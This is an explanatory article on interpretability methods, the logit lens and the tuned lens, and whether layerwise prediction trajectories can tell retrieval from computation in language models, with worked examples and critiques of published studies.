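# Distinguishing Retrieval from Computation with Layerwise Prediction Trajectories

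## Retrieval, computation and the layers of a language model

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Some of its answers, such as the capital of France, seem to be retrieved from memory, while others, such as the value of (4 + 17) × 2, seem to be computed. Both kinds look the same from the outside, since text goes in and a word or a number comes out. Inside, the network processes the text through dozens of layers. Since 2020, researchers have had ways to turn the contents of a middle layer into words, which gives them a record of the highest-ranked answer at each layer. That record may not be enough to tell whether the network retrieved the answer or computed it.

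### From text to prediction

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes a transformer as a stack of layers around a shared channel, called the residual stream. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that may be a few hundred entries long in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. The residual stream at the token's position starts as this vector. Every layer reads the residual stream and adds something to it, which stays there unless a later layer removes it.

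A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions: it reads from the residual stream at one token and adds to the stream at a later one. In "The capital of France is", attention can carry information about "France" to the position of "is", where the model must predict the next token. After attention comes the MLP block (for multi-layer perceptron), which transforms the vector at each position without looking at the others. A recent survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, lists factual recall among the jobs that MLP blocks often do. Leaving out a rescaling step, the survey writes the vector after layer ℓ as

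$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where h′ is the vector once attention has made its addition. Followed back to the first layer, this makes the residual stream a running sum of the original token vector and everything that any layer has added.

After the last layer, a fixed matrix called the unembedding matrix turns the vector into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

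$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the vocabulary held only "Paris", "Lyon" and "the", with logits of 4, 2 and 1, the probabilities would be about 84%, 11% and 4%. The model picks a token, adds it to the text and runs all its layers again to predict the next one. "Earlier" and "later" can therefore refer either to the order of layers within a single prediction or to the order of tokens in the text.

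A lens is any method that turns a middle-layer vector into scores over the vocabulary. The simplest is the logit lens, which applies the model's own unembedding matrix to that vector. Applying a lens at every layer gives a prediction trajectory, which is the sequence of token distributions at one position from the first layer to the last. The readout position is the position being studied, usually the last token before the answer.

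### Two ways to add

Retrieval means producing an answer through a stored link between the question's cues and that answer. The link is normally in the model's weights, the numbers set during training. When the answer comes from the prompt instead, the retrieval is copying. Computation means producing an answer by forming and combining intermediate values, so that the answer changes correctly when the inputs change. An intermediate value is something the model must work out to reach the answer but does not write, such as the 21 in (4 + 17) × 2.

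A program can answer two-digit additions from a table. The table has 10,000 entries, one for each ordered pair of numbers from 00 to 99, and the entry for 47 and 38 is 85. A second program calculates the sum digit by digit. For 47 and 38, it adds the units, 7 + 8 = 15, writes 5 and carries 1. Then it adds the tens and the carry, 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, and writes 8 in front of the 5. Someone who sees only the questions and answers cannot tell the two programs apart, even after asking all 10,000 questions.

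The two programs differ on sums outside the table. The table program has no entry for 147 + 38, while the carrying program repeats its step for one more column and gives 185. They also differ internally. If an engineer stops the carrying program halfway through 47 + 38 and changes the carry from 1 to 0, the answer becomes 75, as it should without a carry. The table program has no carry to change, so the engineer can only overwrite an entry, which makes one sum wrong and leaves the other 9,999 unchanged.

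Maltoni and Ferrara (2023), in *Arithmetic with Language Models*, produced this contrast in a small transformer with about 701,000 parameters. They trained it to add pairs of seven-digit binary numbers, using three quarters of the 16,384 possible pairs. After fewer than 50 passes through the training pairs, it was about as accurate on the remaining quarter as on the pairs it had seen. In a control experiment they made the outputs random, so the model could only memorise them. After 1,000 passes it could reproduce 87.8% of the training answers, but its accuracy on unseen pairs had not improved.

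Success on unseen pairs rules out a plain lookup table but doesn't show what the model does instead. Maltoni and Ferrara thought the carrying procedure was less likely than a kind of smooth arithmetic on internal vectors that represent the sizes of the numbers. They had to examine those vectors to argue for this.

With a large commercial model, even the first step is hard, because hardly anyone knows what its training data contains. The data may include the test questions or their answers, a problem known as contamination. Barez and colleagues report that a single copy of a benchmark in the training data can inflate a model's score. They also point out that two models that give the same outputs for the same inputs may work in very different ways, and one may rely on shortcuts that fail when conditions change.

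Ned Block described an older, philosophical version of the problem in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation a person could type in an hour. There are finitely many, so a large enough team could in principle list them. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and types its next line. It replies sensibly to anything, but Block judged that it has "the intelligence of a toaster". Whether or not he is right about its intelligence, a large enough lookup table can reproduce any behaviour of limited length, so the behaviour alone cannot show what produced it.

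### A difference of degree

The distinction between the two programs is less sharp than the example suggests. McDermott (2013) replies to Block in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*. He starts with a program that works out its replies and turns it into Block's table through a series of mechanical rewriting steps, none of which changes any reply. The main step replaces "read the next input and react to it" with a list of all possible inputs, each with its reaction already worked out. McDermott finds no plausible point along the way at which the program would lose its intelligence.

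The same rewriting works on the program that adds two-digit numbers by carrying. Filling in the units column in advance gives 100 branches, one for each pair of units digits. Each branch already contains the last digit and the carry, so only the tens are left to add. Filling in the tens as well leaves a table of 10,000 finished sums. The version with only the units filled in is part table and part procedure, and there seems to be no good reason to classify it as just one or the other.

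Even the original carrying program needs some way to get 7 + 8 = 15, and the simplest is a table of the 100 single-digit sums. Trained models can contain something similar. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found components of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku that behave like entries in a lookup table. For example, one responds to inputs ending in 6 and 9 and promotes answers ending in 5. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) concluded that the models they studied add using a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised sums.

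Retrieval can take several steps. Block also described his machine as a tree, in which each exchange moves the conversation one branch further down. A long conversation takes many steps, and each one is a lookup. In a transformer, retrieving a capital city may take attention to bring the country's name to the right position and an MLP block to supply the city, without the model computing any intermediate value.

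Asking which intermediate values the model formed, and whether its answer depended on them, is therefore more useful than classifying the answer as retrieved or computed.

### The inference from timing

Prediction trajectories could distinguish retrieval from computation, but only if four assumptions all hold. The test would treat an answer as retrieved if it becomes readable in an early layer and stays readable, and as computed if it appears late, after readable intermediate values. For (4 + 17) × 2, computation would appear as 21 being the top prediction in some middle layer and 42 near the end. The test is appealing because a procedure produces intermediate values before the answer, while a lookup table does not.

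1. The lens decodes correctly. The logit lens treats a middle layer as if it already kept its contents in the format of the last one. Elhage and colleagues found that the unembedding matrix interacts mostly with a fairly small fraction of the residual stream's dimensions, which leaves the rest free for other uses. A model could hold 21 in those other dimensions and the lens would miss it.

2. The readout position is where the work happens. Attention can bring in a finished result from elsewhere. If the model works out 42 at an earlier token and then moves it, the readout position shows a sudden late answer with no intermediate values before it.

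3. The model uses what the lens can read. Information stays in the residual stream until something removes it, so a readable 21 might be a leftover that no later layer consults. To find out, one has to change it and see whether the answer changes, as the engineer did with the carry.

4. Timing tracks the kind of process. Retrieval would have to finish early and computation late, and nothing in the architecture requires that. A stored fact could sit in a late layer, and an easy sum could be done in an early one.

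Some evidence does connect a layer's depth with whether it supports retrieval or computation. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) tested models from the Qwen, LLaMA-3 and Mistral families using language puzzles and activation patching, which replaces part of a model's internal state with the state from another run. Early and middle layers mainly supported factual recall, while deeper layers and certain MLP pathways supported multi-step inference. Disabling the recall components lowered factual precision by up to 15% and left reasoning intact, while disabling the reasoning components impaired multi-step inference by a comparable amount. These results show where the components are but not when an answer becomes readable, because a fact that an early layer retrieves at the position of "France" may still reach the end of the sentence only in a late layer.

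*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) relies on timing more directly. It applies the logit lens to Qwen2.5-Math, a mathematics model from Alibaba, after reinforcement learning with rewards that do not track whether an answer is right. A strong signal for the answer appears at layers 18 to 20, weakens, and returns when the MLP block at layer 23 adds the answer token, a pattern the paper interprets as a memorisation shortcut. In two comparison models, LLaMA-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-1124-7B, the answer's probability stays negligible until the last few layers. The paper takes this as confirmation that the training did not activate such a shortcut in them.

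*A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) casts doubt on the second half of that reading. It compares text that models had memorised with text they had not, and finds that in both cases the probability of the right token rises slowly through the early layers and then jumps in the late ones. The paper attributes the late jump to producing output in general. Memorised tokens differ in how probable they are in the later layers, where the gap is often more than 0.5, rather than in the shape of the curve. If memorised text also shows a late jump, the jump cannot show that memorisation is absent. The comparison is imperfect because reciting a passage and answering a mathematics problem may work differently, and the original interpretation of the mid-layer peak in Qwen2.5-Math could still be right.

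### Signatures for Llama-2-7b

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Chain-of-Thought as Contextual Stabilization and Associative Retrieval*, makes the inference unusually explicit. It examines chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer, in Meta's Llama-2-7b. The post first states what reasoning and retrieval should each look like on four measurements, then tests nine prompts. In one prompt, a coin is in a red jar, the jar is in a blue crate, the crate is in the garage, and the model has to name the room the coin is in.

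| Measurement | Expected if the model reasons | Expected if the model retrieves |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of the final answer | Rises only at the end | High from the first step |
| Swapping internal states between an ordered and a scrambled prompt | Performance collapses | No effect |
| Attention | Goes to earlier steps of the reasoning | Stays on keywords in the prompt |
| Uncertainty about the next token | Jumps at the turning points of the logic | Flat or steadily falling |

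According to the post, the evidence favored retrieval on all four counts. "Garage" had a probability of 99% at the first step and stayed there. About 85% of attention went to the original question. Across the nine prompts, swapping internal states changed the answer's logit by −0.03 to 0.08 times its original value. The post concludes that the model had the answer before it wrote any explanation, and that its chain of thought is associative retrieval, not deduction.

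The post's conclusion does not follow from its measurements, though they may well be right. "Early" in the post means early in the written text, whereas a prediction trajectory runs through the layers at a single position. Llama-2-7b passes through all 32 of its layers before it writes its first token. Given another of the post's prompts, "A is 3. B is 2. C is A plus B", it could add the numbers on that first pass and have 5 ready at the first step. That would be computation, but it would appear as retrieval in the post's table. One commenter asked whether the questions were too easy to need the written reasoning.

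A separate problem with the coin prompt is that "garage" is the only room it mentions. A model could follow the coin from jar to crate to garage, or it could copy the one word that fits "what room". The logit for "garage" would be high from the start either way.

The swap does not help to decide between them. Scrambling the order of the facts does not change the correct answer, so a perfect reasoner would also say "garage" both times. Exchanging internal states between two runs that agree on the answer should change little, whatever the model is doing. A more informative swap would use a second prompt in which the crate is in the attic. If putting part of that run's internal state into the garage run changed the answer to "attic", that would show that this part affects the answer. Swapping only the state that represents the crate's location, and checking that the coin's location changes with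 it, would begin to show whether the model links the facts together.

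## The logit lens: reading middle layers with the model's own output matrix

The Llama-2-7b post tracked an answer through the written text. Tracking it through the layers requires a lens, and the simplest one comes from *interpreting GPT* (2020), a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous author nostalgebraist. *interpreting GPT* examined OpenAI's GPT-2, whose largest version has 48 layers, residual-stream vectors of 1,600 numbers, and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

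The method has four steps:

1. Run the model on a text and save the vector at the readout position after layer ℓ.
2. Normalise the vector, as the model itself does after its last layer. In many current models this means dividing every entry by the root mean square of all the entries, then multiplying each by a fixed weight.
3. Multiply the result by the unembedding matrix to get the logits.
4. Apply softmax.

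In one line, with W_U for the unembedding matrix:

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\right)$$

The logit lens needs no training, which is a large part of its appeal. Normalisation removes the vector's overall size, so a short vector and a long one that point the same way give the same probabilities. A token with 90% probability at layer 10 may therefore still be easy for later layers to overturn, because the vector behind it may be short.

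### Setting the later layers to zero

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, derive the lens from the residual sum. Write u_k for everything that layer k adds, attention and MLP together. In a model with L layers, the output logits are then

$$W_U\,\mathrm{norm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} u_k\Big)$$

Setting every u_k in the sum to zero gives the logit lens. Its readout at layer ℓ is the prediction the model would make if all the later layers added nothing. This prediction is hypothetical, because the model never runs that way.

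At the last layer, there are no later layers' contributions left to set to zero, so the lens gives exactly the model's output. Every prediction trajectory is therefore guaranteed to end at that output, and only the lens's results at earlier layers can be evidence that it is reliable.

### What GPT-2 showed

nostalgebraist ran the lens on GPT-2 as it processed the abstract of the paper on its successor, GPT-3. Some of the earliest readouts were nonsense, such as "Garland". Then came shallow guesses, words of the right part of speech or the right register, and after them better guesses, though some positions skipped a stage. After "an aut", an earlier layer favoured "oreceptor" before the model arrived at "oregressive", which completes "autoregressive". After "model with 175", the top token was "million" for a while and ended up as a comma. The correct word was "billion".

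The model's final choice often ranked near the top by the middle layers, even when it was not yet first. Exceptions included a copied "plasma" that reached the top only in the very last layers.

As nostalgebraist pointed out, a model could rotate its vectors at every layer, do the same work as GPT-2 and give meaningless readouts until the end. He gives two reasons why GPT-2 does not. First, each layer adds to the existing vector in the residual stream, so leaving the vector alone is easy to learn and changing its format is harder. Second, weight decay, a common part of training, penalises large weights by their squares. Very roughly, one layer that makes a change of size 4 incurs a penalty of 16, while four layers that each make a change of size 1 incur a total penalty of 4. Training therefore favours many small steps in a consistent direction.

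This explanation left nostalgebraist with a puzzle. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors into logits, so if the vectors change gradually, the first layers should decode to the input token, but they almost never did. Commenters noted that the post's measure exaggerated the jump away from the input token. On a second look, that token often still ranked in the hundreds or thousands, which is fairly high among 50,257 tokens.

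### When the coordinates differ

The derivation assumes that a middle layer uses the same coordinates as the last one. A model with only two dimensions is enough to show what happens otherwise. Let its vocabulary be "Paris", "Lyon" and "the", leave out normalisation, and give the unembedding matrix these rows:

- Paris: (1, 0)
- Lyon: (0, 1)
- the: (−1, −1)

The model computes a token's logit by multiplying the token's row by the vector, entry by entry, and adding the results. If the final vector after "The capital of France is" is (3, 1), the logits are 3, 1 and −4, and "Paris" gets a probability of 88%.

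Now suppose a middle layer already contains this answer, but rotated 90 degrees anticlockwise. The rotation takes (x, y) to (−y, x), so the vector is (−1, 3) and the logits are −1, 3 and −2.

| Vector | Paris | Lyon | the |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1), output coordinates | 88% | 12% | under 1% |
| (−1, 3), turned by 90 degrees | 2% | 98% | under 1% |

The lens gives "Lyon" with near certainty. The turn loses no information, though, so anyone who knew about it could turn the vector back and read "Paris". The same turn also applies to other prompts. If the answer is Lyon and the final vector is (1, 3), the turned vector is (−3, 1), and the lens gives "the" with a probability of 73%.

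If a later layer adds (4, −2) to the first turned vector, the result is (3, 1) again. The trajectory then switches from "Lyon" to "Paris" at that layer, although the layer only changed the vector's format and did not correct a mistake.

Experiments can partly show how closely real models resemble this example. Belrose and colleagues replaced the layers of Pythia 6.9B, an open model with 32 layers, one at a time with a layer that passes its input on unchanged. Removing the first layer seriously harmed the model's predictions, but removing any other layer made them only slightly worse. A layer that turned everything by 90 degrees would be hard to remove with so little damage, so large single turns after the first layer look unlikely. But applying the lens at layer 10 of that model removes 22 layers at once, and small turns across many layers can add up to a large one, just as thirty turns of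 3 degrees add up to 90.

Belrose and colleagues found signs of such gradual drift in the larger Pythia 12B. They compared how the entries of the residual stream vary together at different layers, and found that these patterns were less alike the further apart two layers were. The pattern at the last layer often differed sharply from those before it, which is a problem for the logit lens because it decodes every layer as if it were the last.

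### When the later layers add a constant

Even with perfectly shared coordinates, setting the later updates to zero is harmless only if they average about zero, and they may not. In the same two-dimensional model, suppose a middle vector is (1, 2), which the lens decodes as "Lyon" with 73% probability. If the later layers add (2, −1) for every prompt, the final vector is (3, 1) and the model outputs "Paris". The lens gives the wrong city even though the later layers do no computation specific to the prompt.

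Constants of this kind matter in practice. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) compared the logit lens on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a lens that has a learned correction for each layer. In about the first third of the layers, nearly all of the difference between the two came from a constant that the correction adds to every vector. Adding this constant brought the readout closer to the model's typical output without using any information from the prompt.

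A lens that ignores such constants can be biased, meaning that it gives some tokens too much or too little probability on average. Belrose and colleagues measured this by averaging the lens's distribution over a large body of text and comparing it with the average of the model's final distribution. If p̄(v) is the model's average probability for token v and q̄(v) is the lens's at some layer, the bias in bits is

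$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p\,\|\,\bar q_\ell) = \sum_v \bar p(v)\,\log_2\frac{\bar p(v)}{\bar q_\ell(v)}$$

On GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, the bias was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. This means the lens's average probability for a typical token from the model's output was roughly 16 to 32 times too low. By comparison, the average predictions of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits, though the second model is 75 times larger.

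Belrose and colleagues conclude that a biased trajectory cannot be interpreted as the model updating its beliefs as evidence comes in. Suppose that the lens gives "the" an average probability of 0.2% at layer 10 and the final layer gives it 5%. Anyone could bet on "the" at the layer-10 odds, without looking at the text, and profit in the long run. A rational forecaster would not offer those odds, because it would already have made any revision it could predict.

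When a token's probability rises through the late layers, part of the rise may therefore be the bias fading. The same token's average rise on unrelated prompts is a sensible baseline. Comparing two prompts at the same layer is safer, since a constant bias affects both.

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) found that tokens outside the thousand most common dominate the lens's top predictions in early layers. They think this is probably just because there are tens of thousands of such tokens. On Pythia-6.9B, the lens also gave common tokens far too little probability in early layers, though this error shrank with depth. Because of this bias, a rare name ranked first in an early layer may be noise even if it looks like a recalled fact.

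GPT-2 has a fixed preference for common tokens. The LessWrong post *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* examined a constant that GPT-2's output step adds to each token's logit at every layer, and found that it correlates at 0.66 with the logarithm of the token's frequency. Subtracting this constant worsened the target token's rank at layer 0 from 43 to 910. Some of the apparently sensible predictions in GPT-2's early layers may therefore depend little on the prompt.

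### When the content is not a next token

The output matrix scores single tokens as candidates for the next position, but much of what a model must represent does not correspond to a single next token. Barez and colleagues give the example of "photoperiodism", which a model may split into several tokens. If a lens shows only "photo", it is unclear whether the vector represents photoperiodism, a photograph or something else.

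Intermediate values are harder to read with the logit lens. A model about to answer (4 + 17) × 2 should output 42, not 21, so it may represent 21 in a direction that does little to promote the token "21". A carry of 1, or a rough estimate of the answer's size, may have no suitable token at all. nostalgebraist anticipated this problem and called the method a lens because it shows only some of what happens inside the model.

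If the lens doesn't show an intermediate value, that is therefore weak evidence that the model never formed one. The model may also never use a value that the lens can read.

### GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT

GPT-2 turned out to be a fortunate first choice. In 2021 nostalgebraist tried other models and found that the lens extracted nothing useful from the GPT-Neo family. As a repair, nostalgebraist ran the middle vector through the model's last layer before decoding it:

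$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell + u_L(h_\ell))\right)$$

The repair helped only in part. On one passage, Belrose and colleagues still got no interpretable predictions from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. They also measured the bias of 4 to 5 bits on the repaired lens.

They found a different fault when the lens was applied to BLOOM, a multilingual open model, and OPT 125M, a small model from Meta. In more than half of the layers, the lens's top token was often the input token at that position. After "The capital of France is", for instance, the lens would return "is". This almost never happened with GPT-2, so the lens was extracting different kinds of information from different models.

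The echo is easy to recognise at the end of a prompt, because it repeats the last token, but it is easier to misinterpret at earlier positions. Someone who decodes the position of "17" in (4 + 17) × 2 and finds "17" may think the model is storing the number for the addition, when it may only be left over from the input.

### Current models

The lens still works on newer models, mostly in their later layers. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, measured how often the lens's top token was the correct answer on five kinds of short prompt with single-token answers. The prompts included sums such as 2 + 5, geography prompts such as "Paris is the capital of", and sequences such as the days of the week. The table gives accuracy at the best layer, with the layer in brackets.

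| Prompts | Gemma-2-2B (26 layers) | Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) | Mistral-7B (32 layers) | Qwen2.5-7B (28 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 68.6% (23) | 99.5% (29) | 69.5% (30) | 93.5% (26) |
| Geography | 28.4% (25) | 68.0% (25) | 54.0% (25) | 59.0% (25) |
| Sequences | 71.1% (24) | 82.0% (31) | 73.5% (31) | 78.0% (26) |
| Opposites and similar | 51.2% (24) | 71.5% (31) | 65.0% (31) | 50.0% (26) |
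| Analogies | 45.1% (24) | 41.5% (29) | 76.5% (31) | 38.5% (26) |

These figures reflect both the quality of the lens and the ability of the model, since the lens can't find an answer the model hasn't learned. But Gemma-2-2B answered 60% of the geography prompts correctly, while the lens never exceeded about 28%.

Unstated intermediate facts are harder to read than answers. Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, used questions that need two facts, such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. Spain is the bridge entity, the middle item that the question doesn't name. Simulated peers insisted on a wrong answer, and the researchers looked at cases where the model gave in. In layers chosen beforehand, the logit lens put the original bridge entity among its top 100 tokens more often than an unrelated entity by only 6 percentage points for Qwen3.5-4B, 0 for Qwen3.6-27B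 and 5 for Gemma-4-E4B. With the Jacobian lens, a newer method, the differences were 85, 22 and 24 points.

The gap is real but somewhat overstates the newer lens's advantage. For Qwen3.6-27B, Ni and Zou had picked layers where the newer lens already did better on other questions. The logit lens also tended to place the bridge entity above the control, but further down the ranking. When Gemma answered alone, before any peers responded, the two lenses were nearly level, at 82 and 78 points.

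On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the logit lens produced mostly fragments until just over halfway through the layers. After that, it recovered much of what the Jacobian lens did, and Gurnee and colleagues call the logit lens "a very useful tool" in practice. In the LessWrong replication on GPT-2, by contrast, the logit lens beat the Jacobian lens at all 11 layers tested.

### Late formation or late translation

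When the logit lens first reveals an answer at layer 20, the model may have formed the answer there, or it may have formed it earlier and only then moved it into output coordinates. The readout is the same in both cases.

One way to estimate the share of translation is to measure how much earlier the right answer appears with a corrected lens. *Darkness Visible* (2026) did this for a 12-layer model on 204,800 tokens. The plain lens ranked the correct next token first 10.8% of the time at layer 6, and the corrected lens nearly matched that at layer 2. In later layers the gain was only about one layer, with the corrected lens at 29.7% at layer 8 and the plain lens at 29.5% at layer 9. The large early gain is less convincing, because if the correction works as it does in Claude, much of that gain comes from guessing common tokens.

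Billa found a far larger gap with a more flexible decoder, a small neural network trained to adjust the vectors before decoding. On Gemma-2-2B, this network got 91% of the sequence prompts right at layer 5, while the logit lens had zero accuracy on all five kinds of prompt up to layer 15. A simpler corrected lens found answers only 2 to 5 layers earlier than the logit lens. Billa concludes that the model holds the answers early, in a form that no simple change of coordinates can decode.

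The trained network may be computing part of the answer itself. After "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday," it only has to learn that a vector containing "Wednesday" should yield "Thursday", and on the sequence prompts it already passed 50% at layer 1. Barez and colleagues object to complex decoders in general because they can show that an answer is computable from a vector without showing that the model has computed it. So a flexible decoder may detect an answer before the model computes it, while the logit lens may detect it only some layers afterward.

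The same doubt applies to *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, which also used the logit lens. It found that LLaMA-3.1-8B's answers appear in late layers, but they may have formed earlier.

Billa's results are also a small, direct test of the idea that retrieval finishes early and computation late. Naming the country a capital belongs to is a clear case of retrieval, while even a small sum might involve some computation. In Gemma-2-2B, neither answer was readable in the first 16 layers. The sums then peaked at layer 23 and the countries at layer 25, the opposite of the predicted order. Small sums may well be memorised too, so this is only weak evidence against the idea, but it doesn't support a rule that labels late answers as computed.

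## The tuned lens: training a translator for each layer

The logit lens goes wrong when a middle layer uses different coordinates from the last one, and when the later layers add a constant that the lens leaves out. Both errors follow regular patterns, so a trained correction can remove much of them. In 2023 Belrose and colleagues proposed such a correction, the tuned lens, which adjusts the vector before the unembedding matrix scores it:

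$$q_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\right)$$

Multiplying by the square matrix A_ℓ and then adding the vector b_ℓ is an affine map. Belrose and colleagues call the pair a translator, and each layer has its own. If A_ℓ leaves every vector unchanged and b_ℓ is zero, the formula gives the logit lens.

### What the matrix and the constant correct

In the two-dimensional model of the previous section, the middle vector (−1, 3) was the output vector (3, 1) turned by 90 degrees, and the logit lens read it as "Lyon". This matrix turns it back:

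$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A\begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The readout is now "Paris". In the other example, the later layers added (2, −1) to every vector. With b set to (2, −1), the middle vector (1, 2) becomes (3, 1), and the readout is again "Paris".

The logit lens assumes that later layers add nothing. In a real model, b replaces that assumption with a learned constant. The matrix A corrects for the gradual drift in coordinates and for outlier dimensions, which are entries of the residual stream that vary far more than the rest. Belrose and colleagues found that two of these appear at layer 4 of Pythia 12B and dominate the statistics of the stream from there on. One huge entry can dominate the normalisation step and shrink everything else, so the logit lens may fail at a layer only because of an outlier,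 which a trained matrix can scale down.

### Training

The model itself stays frozen. Training runs it on ordinary text and adjusts A and b to minimise the average KL divergence between the model's final distribution p and the lens's distribution:

$$\min_{A_\ell,\,b_\ell}\ \mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\,|\,x)\,\|\,q_\ell(\cdot\,|\,x)\big)\right]$$

The lens is trained to match the model's own prediction, not the true next token. If a model wrongly favours "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, training pushes the lens towards "Sydney" too. Belrose and colleagues chose this target because a decoder trained on correct answers may learn facts that the model doesn't have.

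Each translator starts as the logit lens and trains for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens, or about 65 million tokens. Training a full set takes less than an hour on a machine with eight GPUs. For the largest GPT-2, each translator has 1,600 × 1,600 + 1,600 parameters, or about 2.6 million. Training a new unembedding matrix for each layer instead would require 80 million parameters each, and Belrose and colleagues found that these matrices trained more slowly and often ended up predicting worse.

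### Fit and transfer

They measured prediction quality by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same uncertainty as the prediction. On the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every depth, and its results varied less between separately trained models. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, it greatly reduced the bias and gave readable predictions in layers where the logit lens gave none.

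The tuned lens's lower perplexity is unsurprising, because its training starts from the logit lens and minimises the distance to the model's output. Some of the improvement may come from the constant b, which is the same for every prompt.

Transfer between layers is more informative. Belrose and colleagues applied the translator for one layer of Pythia 12B to other layers and measured how much worse it predicted. Predictions worsened only a little on nearby layers, and worsened more as the statistics of the two layers diverged, as we would expect if representations drift slowly from layer to layer. The Spearman correlation between the layers' statistical similarity and the worsening was −0.78, on a scale from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two rankings agree.

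Translators also still work after a model is fine-tuned. On Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA 13B, a lens trained on LLaMA worked nearly as well as one trained on Vicuna itself. The difference was at most 0.3 bits per byte on general text and was not significant on a set of conversations. Researchers can therefore use one fixed lens throughout fine-tuning, which makes a change in the trajectory less likely to come from the lens.

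The method also works outside transformers. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) trained tuned lenses for Mamba and RWKV, two families of recurrent networks, and again found lower perplexity than with the logit lens at each layer. In Mamba's earliest layers, though, even the tuned lens mostly returned the input token, which Paulo and colleagues attribute to Mamba's use of the same matrix for input and output.

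### Testing the lens against the model

A lens can predict the output well while relying on features that the model ignores. Belrose and colleagues tested for this with a method called causal basis extraction, which works as follows:

1. Choose a direction v in the residual stream and erase it, by replacing each vector's component along v with the average component over the data.
2. Measure how much this changes the lens's output. With r(h, v) for the vector after erasure and f for the lens, the influence of v is

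$$\sigma(v; f) = \mathbb{E}_h\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(h)\,\|\,f(r(h,v))\big)\right]$$

3. Find the direction with the most influence, then the most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on.
4. Erase each of these directions inside the model, at the same layer and at all token positions. Let the remaining layers run, and measure how much the model's output changes.

At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the Spearman correlation between a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model was 0.89. No direction had a large influence on the lens but little on the model. However, even directions with almost no effect on the lens changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits.

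A second test, stimulus-response alignment, measures whether the lens's output and the model's output change in the same way when the vector is edited. The edit replaces the vector's content along the ten directions that most influence the lens with content from another, randomly chosen text. The change in the lens's output is the stimulus, and the change in the model's output is the response. Belrose and colleagues compared the two with a kind of cosine similarity between changes in log-probability, weighted towards likely tokens. If an edit makes "dog" more likely in both outputs and "cat" less likely in both, the score is high. In Pythia 160M, alignment rose towards the later layers and was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer.

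These are good tests of whether the lens depends on the right directions, but weaker tests of what it leaves out. The search selects directions that change the lens's output, so it may miss one that holds an intermediate value such as 21. The results are also averages over general text, which contains few sums or two-step questions.

The tests also don't show that everything in a trajectory relates to the answer. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed three vision-language models pictures of coloured shapes and asked whether a particular object was present. Classifiers given only the tuned-lens scores of two tokens, in effect "yes" and "no", could recover much about features the question hadn't mentioned, such as the object's material. So two trajectories can differ for reasons unrelated to how the model reached its answer.

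The largest gap is that both tests check which information the lens uses and not how far the model has got with it.

### From France to Paris

The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final answer at every layer, including layers where the model has not produced that answer yet. If an affine map can compute the answer from the information available at that layer, training will favour that map.

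In a small example model, the residual stream has eight numbers. The first four are flags for "France", "Japan", "capital wanted" and "currency wanted". The last four are the logits of "Paris", "Tokyo", "euro" and "yen", and the unembedding matrix reads only these. An MLP block at layer 20 looks up the answer and raises its logit. At layer 15, after a question about the capital of France, the "France" and "capital wanted" flags are 1 and everything else is 0. Nothing in the vector encodes "Paris" yet, so the logit lens gives each of the four answers 25%.

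The tuned lens at layer 15 can learn to fill in the last four numbers itself:

- Paris = 4 × France + 4 × capital wanted
- Tokyo = 4 × Japan + 4 × capital wanted
- euro = 4 × France + 4 × currency wanted
- yen = 4 × Japan + 4 × currency wanted

For the capital of France, the logits are 8, 4, 4 and 0, and "Paris" gets 96%. The same matrix works equally well for the other three questions. It contains a small lookup table, so the trajectory shows "Paris" five layers before the model itself retrieves it.

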